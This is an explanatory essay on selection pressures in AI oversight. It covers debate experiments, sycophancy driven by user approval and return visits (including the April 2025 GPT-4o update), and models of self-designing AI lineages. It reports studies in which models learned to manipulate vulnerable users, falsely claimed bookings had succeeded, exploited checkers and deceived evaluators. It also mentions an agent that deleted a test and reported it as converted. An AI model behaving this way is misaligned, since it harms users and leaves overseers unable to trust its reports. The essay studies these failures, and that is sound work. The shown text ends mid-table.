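The theoretical argument for optimism about debate comes from the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge limited to quick calculations can solve only easy problems alone. With one adviser, the judge can also solve problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku. Two perfect debaters extend the judge's reach much further, to *PSPACE*, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

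Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks the false count, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge can easily check whether that number is prime, so a few additions and this one check are enough to catch a false total, even if the judge could never count all the primes.

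The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes. It also assumes that a false answer always breaks down into smaller false claims until one is simple enough to check, which may not be true of a question about politics or medicine. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption of perfect play. It shows that the side with the correct answer has the higher expected reward even if its computing time is limited, provided that a suitable set of debate rules exists for that type of question.

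Debate also needs some facts that neither side can fake. As Irving and colleagues note, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees it. In the Old Bailey game, a defence lawyer could say that the surveillance video doesn't exist, and the juror would need some way to find out which side was telling the truth.

### Early evidence for debate

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a way to prove their claims. The debaters argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they could read but the judge couldn't. When they quoted the story, a program checked the quotation and marked it as verified or unverified. For comparison, the judge sometimes heard instead from a single *consultant*, who argued for the right answer half the time and the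 wrong answer otherwise.

| Help for the judge | Correct verdicts by a model judge | Correct verdicts by human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the persuaders more persuasive by having them write several arguments each time and letting another model choose the one most likely to win over the judge. With a single consultant, this selection made the judge less accurate, because consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. With two debaters, optimising for the same metric, the judge's approval, made the judge more accurate, because the side with the right answer improved more.

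The result depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Their debaters also differed from the judge only in what they had read, not in how well they could reason. The debaters had been through training that encourages honesty, so debate might work less well with models that try to deceive.

The comparison may also be unfair to consultants. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in the main experiments where debate did better, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. If they could choose, most models would argue for the answer they think is right, and a judge who trusted them would do better.

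### When debate helps

Unlike the judges in Khan's experiment, those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) could see the whole problem. One model solved a problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were programming tasks and visual puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict.

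Adding a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge mostly got better at rejecting wrong solutions, accepting 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them. This matters for training because every wrong solution the judge accepts earns a reward.

To succeed, a pairing needed a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often once a critic was involved. It seems to have reported the critic's disagreement instead of testing whether it was right. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues regard these two conditions as a well-supported hypothesis.

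A full debate may not be necessary. The judge did just as well when it saw only the critic's first response, without the rebuttals. The benefit apparently came more from an independent second opinion than from the exchange of arguments. Leaving out the rebuttals would make the method less expensive to run, but it is unclear whether longer debates matter during training, when the debaters would have time to learn how to exploit the judge.

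Other recent results also depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate on questions requiring expert knowledge of ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate made human judges more accurate. Its effect on weaker language models ranged from a significant improvement to a decline, and in most settings they gained much less than people did. This is a problem for the cheapest version of debate, in which a small model judges millions of debates and people check a few.

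*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having the two advisers work through their disagreement together instead of competing. The weakest judge did 6.3 percent better this way than with a debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. Weak judges may find it easier to follow an agreement reached step by step than to pick a winner between two skilled opponents. But the method removes the conflict of interest that discourages lying in a debate. If the advisers were rewarded for convincing the judge together, neither would have a reason to expose the other's lies.

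Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test in advance whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Both tests are easy when a program can verify who was right. But debate is attractive because of the questions that no program can settle, and a developer would first need another reliable source of correct answers to run the tests on those.

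## Rewarding approval and engagement

Users give developers a free score for chatbot conversations, most of which have no answer key or judge. Some users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and all leave a record of how long they stayed and whether they came back. Social media companies have ranked posts by similar records for years, so there is already a good deal of evidence about what such scores select for.

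### What the two signals measure

*Approval* is what users say about a reply through a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. It measures how the reply struck them at the time. It misses what they couldn't see, such as a booking that failed in the background, and effects that come later or fall on other people. Someone who asks whether to lend money to a brother can rate the advice in seconds but may need a year to find out whether it was good, and the brother doesn't rate it. The easiest ways to raise approval are to agree with users, flatter them and leave out bad news.

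*Engagement* is what users do, such as clicking, replying, staying for an hour or returning the next day. It can be measured for every user, including the many who never rate anything, but it doesn't show why they act. An angry reply counts the same as a grateful one, so a social media feed can easily raise engagement by provoking people. A chatbot can raise it by ending every answer with another question or by acting like a friend.

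Some kinds of engagement can fall when the service improves. If one chatbot fixes a spreadsheet formula on the first try and another needs five attempts, the worse one gets the longer session. Return visits are a better measure here because people who waste ten minutes on a formula may not come back, though people also return to services they have become dependent on.

### Why sycophancy scores well

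*Sycophancy* means telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did, on average. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster in this set to be in the wrong, but the models still sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

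They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either took their side or didn't. On a seven-point scale, people whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, where people imagined being in a conflict, the effects on their judgment were larger.

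Giving the reply a neutral, machine-like tone didn't weaken these effects on judgment, and neither did telling people it came from an AI. People trusted the source less when told it was an AI rather than a human, but its agreement swayed them just as much.

The experiments compared agreement only with disapproval, not with a neutral response, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. They also measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did. But if real users behave the same way, sycophancy covaries positively with both approval and engagement, and a selection loop that uses either score will favour it.

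*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether models agree with users only because they can't tell that the users are wrong. It took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's answer and reasoning, either as a user's objection to the answer it had just given or as one of two answers to compare side by side. The eight models tested were more likely to accept the same argument when it was presented as a user's objection. They also gave in more readily to a casual remark than to a formal critique, even when the remark offered no real justification.

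So models sometimes defer to a user even when they could have picked the better answer. Training on approval would explain this, though the experiment doesn't show the cause. The best-documented case of such training making a model more sycophantic comes from OpenAI.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it every few months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reinforcement learning stage of these updates combines several reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model.

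The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example shows how several harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 0.3 higher on user feedback. If user feedback has a share *w* of the total weight, the flattering reply's overall advantage is

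0.3*w* − 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.5*w* − 0.2

This is negative as long as *w* is below 0.4. Suppose *w* starts at 0.2 and three separate changes would each raise it by 0.1. Testing any one of them alone gives a *w* of 0.3, and the candid reply still wins. With all three, *w* is 0.5 and training starts to favour flattery. (OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.)

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users got the new model while others kept the old one, and the users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It released the model because of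 the good evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' impressions.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

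### Return visits and the choice of a model

OpenAI's account mentions "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, but gives no details. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success by that April.

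Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and tested the handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores on users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH pushed too hard to continue the conversation and gave too much praise, but OpenAI released it anyway.

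User approval was part of the training reward and helped make the candidates sycophantic. When people then chose among the candidates, approval and return visits both counted in favour of HH. Neither account describes return visits as a training reward, but a metric can exert selection pressure without being one.

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was also somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains, and because it was selecting a whole model, it kept the sycophancy along with them.

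In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o. Platformer reported that this set off the largest user backlash in the company's history, and OpenAI soon restored access. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

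OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 13, 2026. About 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at 100,000 people. Some said no other model understood them the same way. A developer guided only by user requests would have kept the model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, and some of these people might have had one without it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include only about seven such people, and their experience would hardly affect the average, however bad it was.

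### Training on thumbs-up

Researchers had already studied how a model might treat such a minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained it to produce more of what users liked and less of what they disliked, then repeated the process with the updated model. They used four settings:

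- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use. The model learned to encourage it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and later gave better ratings if they had tried it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
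- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme they were.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. But Williams and colleagues had set up the simulated users to reward it, and they acknowledge that the third setting in particular is unrealistic. So they also tested the therapy setting with only a small share of users who would reward bad advice. They called these users *gameable* and described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and made their own decisions.

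Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when their descriptions didn't say they were gullible, as long as something in the text set them apart.

To see why training produces this split, suppose that 2 percent of users are gameable and approve only of harmful encouragement, while everyone else approves only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 percent approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2 percent. A model that tells the groups apart and gives each the response it approves of gets 100 percent. The developer sees approval two points higher than with sound advice for everyone. Someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

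Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. Scores often stayed the same after training, even when all users were gameable. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. The benchmark questions don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it did improve the model's benchmark scores, which could make a developer think the problem was solved. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead nudged users away from booking. The second model was less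 likely to flag a question like whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

They also gave trained models a private space to reason before answering. There, the models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although the researchers hadn't trained them to reason this way. The reasoning is therefore a poor warning sign, since a reader may mistake it for concern for the user. It also doesn't establish whether the models knowingly manipulated users, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

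The study involved no real users, partly because training a chatbot on real people in these settings would be unethical. The GPT-4o update is later evidence that thumbs-up data from real users can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show that the model learned to single out vulnerable people.

### Competing for customers, voters and followers

Approval can also come from an audience that chooses between rivals. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model played 20 different people and, as each person, chose between two versions of a text. In the simpler training method, the writing models learned to imitate the version that most of the 20 chose. In the other, called *text feedback*, they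 also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on new products, candidates and stories. Another language model checked the texts for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | Texts with false claims before training | Texts with false claims after training |
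|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which wasn't in the product description. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the figure in the news story was at least 78. Such details may make a text more vivid, and the simulated audience couldn't check them.

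The best-known result is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, which came from the Qwen model's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. More than 95 percent of its posts still passed the disinformation check. The Llama model also won more votes from followers in that task, but its disinformation fell by 29 percent. El and Zou's summary pairs some gains in sales and votes with increases in harm from a different model or training method, so it's safer to compare numbers within each row of the results table.

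The results suggest that competing for an audience usually, but not inevitably, makes a model somewhat less truthful. El and Zou also checked whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences for sales pitches, but not for elections or social media. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56 percent of the time, close to its win rate in the simulation.

A developer might respond by forbidding each trick as it turns up. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated institutions with written rules and a score. A model reads the rules and writes a plan, and a second model works out which actions the plan involves and what score they earn. When a plan succeeds by using a loophole, the system adds a rule against that loophole, which later plans must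 also obey.

One of these environments concerns engagement on social media. When Liu and colleagues prompted the model repeatedly without changing its weights, showing it the growing list of rules each time, its best score was 720. With reinforcement learning, the best score was about 25 times as high. Across all the environments, new rules often closed the shallow loopholes but pushed the model towards subtler ones, and the process didn't stabilize.

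This set-up encourages searching for loopholes more than ordinary training does, because a plan earns extra reward for beating the best score so far. No real people saw the posts, so the score of 720 and its improvement mean little outside the simulation. But the experiment suggests that a developer can't count on fixing a flawed engagement score with a list of banned tricks.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

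Social media feeds have been optimized for engagement for much longer than chatbots have. A ranking system predicts how likely a user is to click on, share or reply to each post, and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. Posts are the variants in this selection loop, and people who want an audience write more posts like the ones that did well.

In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, with the stated aim of getting people to talk to friends and family more and passively watch videos less. Internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021 describe a points system in which a like was worth 1 point and a substantial comment 30. Arguments attract a lot of comments, and Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted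 towards negative posts because of it. One Polish party said its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80 percent. These are the parties' own estimates, but they indicate that people adapted to the metric, much as Goodhart described.

People might still want a feed full of angry posts. To test this, Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

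The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, measured in standard deviations among the most recent tweets. A difference of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| The reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
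| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the engagement ranking chose. But they preferred the most recent political tweets to the ones it chose, and anger was the emotion it amplified most in political tweets. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so time spent was a poor measure of which political tweets they wanted.

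A newer study of 715 X users had similar results. According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the researchers asked people about their values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that fitted them. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's use of engagement, since people are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with.

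Neither study shows that feeds change people permanently. Milli and colleagues measured reactions right after each tweet, and they cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on political hostility. Those experiments changed what some users saw while everyone else kept posting as before, so they couldn't measure what happens when a ranking changes what people write, as it apparently did for the Polish party.

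### When engagement reflects real value

People tend to return to things that help them. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer who ignored both signals would miss many faults.

Engagement is the best evidence of quality when users soon find out whether the product worked, suffer the consequences if it didn't, and can easily switch to another. A programmer whose coding assistant keeps breaking things will notice within hours and try a different one. Someone who gets bad advice about a quarrel may never find out it was bad, and some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel. Return rates can therefore be much better evidence of quality for a coding assistant than for a chatbot that gives personal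 advice.

In 2024, OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harms people, because lonely or unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. But a metric that adds up hours of use gives the heaviest users the most weight and counts their long sessions as a success whatever the cause.

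A platform may not need to maximise engagement to keep its users happy. Northwestern (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared three feeds: one based on engagement, one that showed the newest posts first, and one that ranked very frequent posters and probably toxic posts lower. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

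Another option is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing, from each user's roughly 20 tweets, the ten that the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced this hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The results might be different with a larger pool of tweets.

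Asking people what they want solves less of the problem for chatbots than for social media. A user who can't resist replying to an infuriating post may well say afterwards that they don't want more like it. But Cheng's participants sincerely rated the sycophantic model as better after an eight-turn conversation, and more reflection wouldn't have told them how the other person saw the quarrel.

Measuring engagement over a longer period doesn't always help either. Some researchers who study feeds have proposed measuring return visits instead of clicks, because a misleading headline can get a click without giving the reader a reason to come back. That may work for headlines, but with HH, people came back more often to the more sycophantic model, so using return visits made the problem worse.

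A delayed measure is useful only if it measures results. A developer could ask a month later whether the user's booking existed when they arrived, or whether two friends who had fallen out are speaking again. Few people answer such questions, so training would require a reward model to predict the answers, and the chatbot could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Comparing two finished candidates takes much less data. If 53 percent of one candidate's users and 50 percent of the other's say a month later that the advice helped, about 4,400 answers per candidate would usually be enough to detect the difference. The developer would have to delay the release for that month, even if the daily return rate already favoured one candidate.

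## Selection across generations of AI systems

In the loops described so far, people or fixed training procedures produce the variants, but AI systems increasingly do some of this work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes *recursive self-improvement* as a process in which AI helps with AI research, leading to better AI systems that then help even more. A system can write code for the next generation, produce data to train it, or divide the research among specialised agents.

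*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) defines a narrower process, recursive self-design. An AI proposes changes to a system, scores on an external task influence which descendants are kept, and later rounds start from those descendants. Changes to the system's prompts, tools or code are enough, even if it doesn't rewrite its own weights.

AI systems that design their successors add a new source of variation to selection. The mutations that produced Sims's falling creatures were random, so height built up only as lucky changes appeared. A system designing its successor can make large changes at once and choose them to raise the score. This affects the second term of the Price equation, the average change from parent to offspring. If selection raises average honesty by 0.1 per generation, but systems design successors that are 0.3 less honest than themselves, average honesty falls by 0.2 per generation,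 even though the more honest systems get more resources.

### A tree of programs

Even when AI systems design their own successors, people can still decide which ones to run. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this process. In the usual biological model, organisms move between genotypes through small, reversible mutations. Harris replaced this with an infinite tree that starts from one program and branches into all the successors that program might design, then all the successors those might design, and so on. No branch leads back to an earlier program.

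Each program has a set of *design probabilities*, the chances that it produces one successor or another. People don't control these in the model, because they depend on what the program does when it runs. (In practice, developers can at least tell a system what kind of successor to design.) People do control each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing resources they give to its descendants. They can base it on test scores or on their own judgment. The amount of a given successor in the next generation is then

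amount of parent × fitness of parent × design probability

For example, if a program has a fitness of 2 and designs successor X 75 percent of the time and successor Y 25 percent of the time, one unit of the program turns into 1.5 units of X and 0.5 units of Y.

A program's own fitness says little about its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of only 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit of each, the two lineages grow like this:

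| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants of A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Descendants of B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 512 |

Harris measures this with the *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which a lineage grows per generation in the long run. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. A lineage with a lower exponent than the whole population eventually shrinks to a negligible share. A child's exponent can never exceed its parent's, because the child's descendants are also the parent's. Over time, selection therefore removes every branch that has lost the potential for the fastest growth.

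B survives its poor start because people in this example give it some resources. If a developer ran only the top-scoring program, B's fitness would be 0 and its better descendants would never exist. The example also shows that a trait can spread without raising the score of the system that has it. B's lineage still wins even if B's only advantage is that it designs successors that are good at fooling the tests.

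### When fitness rises

The statistician Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that if offspring are exact copies of their parents, average fitness rises in each generation by its variance divided by its average. This rule can fail when offspring mutate, because a genotype with very high fitness may lose out to a less fit one if most of its mutated offspring do badly. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

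Programs that redesign themselves are even further from exact copying. If each program designs only one successor, and that successor has half its fitness, fitness falls towards zero. People can't prevent this by allocating resources differently, because they have only one candidate to choose from. Harris points out that an intelligent system might design a worse successor because a temporary drop in fitness could be a necessary step towards later success.

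Fitness is sure to rise if the population keeps its best programs. Harris's condition for this, *η-locking*, requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy of itself. The copy has the same fitness, and it and its descendants produce only further copies. If fitness also has an upper bound, average fitness approaches the highest level that any program in the tree can reach, and nearly all the population ends up close to that level.

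To see why, suppose that η is 5 percent and the highest reachable fitness is 10. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 9.95 multiply by 9.95 each generation, and programs with a fitness of 9.9 or less multiply more slowly. An unlocked program might have a fitness above 9.9, but at least 5 percent of its offspring are locked copies, so it leaves at most 9.5 unlocked offspring. The locked copies with a fitness above 9.9 therefore take over. The same argument works for any threshold close enough to 10.

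Under a weaker condition, where each program has only a 5 percent chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness may go up and down forever. The only guarantee is that its long-run geometric mean is at least 5 percent of the maximum, or 0.5 in this example.

Developers can easily approximate locking, since they can save an exact copy of a model and keep using it until something better appears. But the theorem doesn't establish how long the process takes. The "highest reachable" fitness is also only the highest among the designs these systems would produce, and the best possible design may be far fitter.

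If fitness has no upper bound, locking doesn't stop bad programs from reappearing in large numbers. Suppose each breakthrough program is far fitter than everything before it, but 10 percent of its offspring are locked copies, 1 percent are the next breakthrough and 89 percent are worthless. Each time, the new program's offspring far outnumber the older copies. Average fitness grows without limit, although nearly nine-tenths of every new generation is worthless.

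### What the fittest systems are worth to people

A system with high fitness gets many resources but isn't necessarily useful. Harris therefore gives each program a separate *utility*, its value to people, which may be only loosely related to its fitness. If average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, the population's expected utility approaches the average utility of programs with maximum fitness.

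Evolution toward maximum fitness is beneficial only if the fittest programs are also good ones. In the reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. If utility depends on fitness in the same way, successful evolution moves the population beyond the fitness level where utility is highest and keeps it beyond that level.

The other danger is a utility with no lower bound. Suppose an ordinary program does one unit of good, but one program in a million does 100 million units of harm. Average utility is then about −99. Locking makes programs with low fitness rarer, but they may do so much harm that making them rarer doesn't help. In Harris's extreme case, a program with zero fitness has a utility of minus infinity, so even a tiny chance of one makes expected utility minus infinity. Harris recommends putting an upper bound on fitness,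 but that doesn't solve this problem because it doesn't limit the harm.

#### Selection for capability and deception

Harris also considers what happens if a system can gain resources by deceiving its evaluators. Fitness is then the sum of one part that comes from real capability and another that comes from deception. The two traits evolve independently, so a deceptive system is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. Harris proves that, with locking and bounded fitness, both parts rise to their highest reachable levels. This is because total fitness approaches its maximum, which it can only do if both parts approach theirs.

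Suppose two equally capable systems each get 5 units of fitness from their capability, and one gets another 2 from deception, meaning any behaviour that raises an evaluator's opinion without any capability behind it. If both systems only copy themselves, the deceptive one will have about 29 times as many copies as the other after ten generations.

Punishing deception keeps selection from favouring it only if people catch enough of it. The outcome depends on the most successful deception strategy that the systems ever reach. If evaluators detect nine strategies and cut the resources of every system that uses them, but a tenth still works, selection moves the population towards the tenth.

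The result also depends on the assumption that capability and skill at deception are independent. A system with limited memory or computing time might have to give up some capability to become better at deceiving people, and then the fittest system might not deceive much. But the skills that make a system capable might also make it better at deception, and deception would then increase faster over generations.

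#### Would objective criteria help?

Harris provisionally advises basing reproduction on performance at a well-defined computational task, with no human judgment involved. Harris thinks this could remove the selection pressure for deceiving people in particular, but acknowledges that reward hacking would still be possible.

The same theorem shows the limits of this advice. If systems can raise their scores by exploiting a checker, and these exploits add to fitness independently of capability, then both exploitation and capability rise to their highest reachable levels. The programs in the GenProg and Ofria experiments evolved such exploits under fully automatic scoring.

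Deception of people can also return indirectly. Developers would presumably look at some of the winning systems and discard those they caught cheating, so a system that hid its cheating would have an advantage. It could act like the coding agent in Transluce's data that deleted a test and reported it as converted. Taking people out of the process entirely would remove that advantage, but then nobody would catch the exploits the checker missed.

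Harris's narrower point still seems right. An automatic score gives no direct reward for flattery or false explanations, and a developer who finds a loophole can close it and score all the candidates again. Weaknesses in human judgment are harder to fix. Whether automatic scoring makes the systems safer depends on how well the score covers what people want, which the model doesn't address.

The model also leaves out many factors that could make real self-designing systems dangerous or safe. Harris's programs don't communicate, combine their code, or adjust their designs to what people or other programs do. A system that could study its evaluators before designing its successor might find a way to deceive them much sooner.

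### A simulation of deceptive beliefs

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates AI models that each hold a set of "beliefs". Each belief has one number for its effect on the model's score in an alignment test and another for its true value to the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but has negative true value.

In each generation, the test questions bring out some of each model's beliefs, and the average effect of those beliefs determines its score. Models with higher scores have more offspring, and true value has no direct influence on reproduction. A parameter β sets the selection pressure. A model that scores 0.1 above another is about 1.1 times as likely to be chosen as a parent when β is 1, and about 4.5 times as likely when β is 15.

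Eicher first varied the correlation *ρ* between a belief's test effect and its true value. Before any selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/2π

This is 25 percent when the correlation is zero and still about 10 percent when it is 0.8. Eicher then let the population evolve 50 times at each setting, with children inheriting their parents' beliefs unchanged.

| What Eicher varied | Final true value | Final share of deceptive beliefs |
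|---|---|---|
| Correlation, from 0 to 1 | −0.03 to 0.40 | 35% down to 0% |
| Selection pressure, across all settings | 0.17 to 0.23 | 19% to 21% |

The correlation therefore mattered far more than the selection pressure. Stronger selection mostly made the population reach the same result sooner, since there were no new beliefs to find. The final test score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the correlation, so a developer who looked only at scores couldn't have told a worthless test from a perfect one.

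In the next version, beliefs came from three clusters: benign beliefs that score well, neutral ones that score a little above zero, and harmful ones that score as well as the benign ones. Deceptive beliefs made up about 32 percent of the final population when the harmful cluster supplied 10 percent of the beliefs, and about 55 percent when it supplied half. In the first case, more than 10 percent of beliefs were probably deceptive at the start, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also have a positive test effect and a negative value. The share of deceptive beliefs therefore probably less than tripled.

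Eicher then added *mutation*, which replaces some of a child's beliefs with others from the full pool, giving strong selection new beliefs to act on. At a β of 15, the final test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. But as β rose from 1 to 15, the true value of the mutating population fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083.

Eicher tried several ways to protect the population and compared each with a baseline in which the test and the evaluators stayed the same.

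| Change | Effect on test score | Effect on true value |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the tests to target common deceptive beliefs | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
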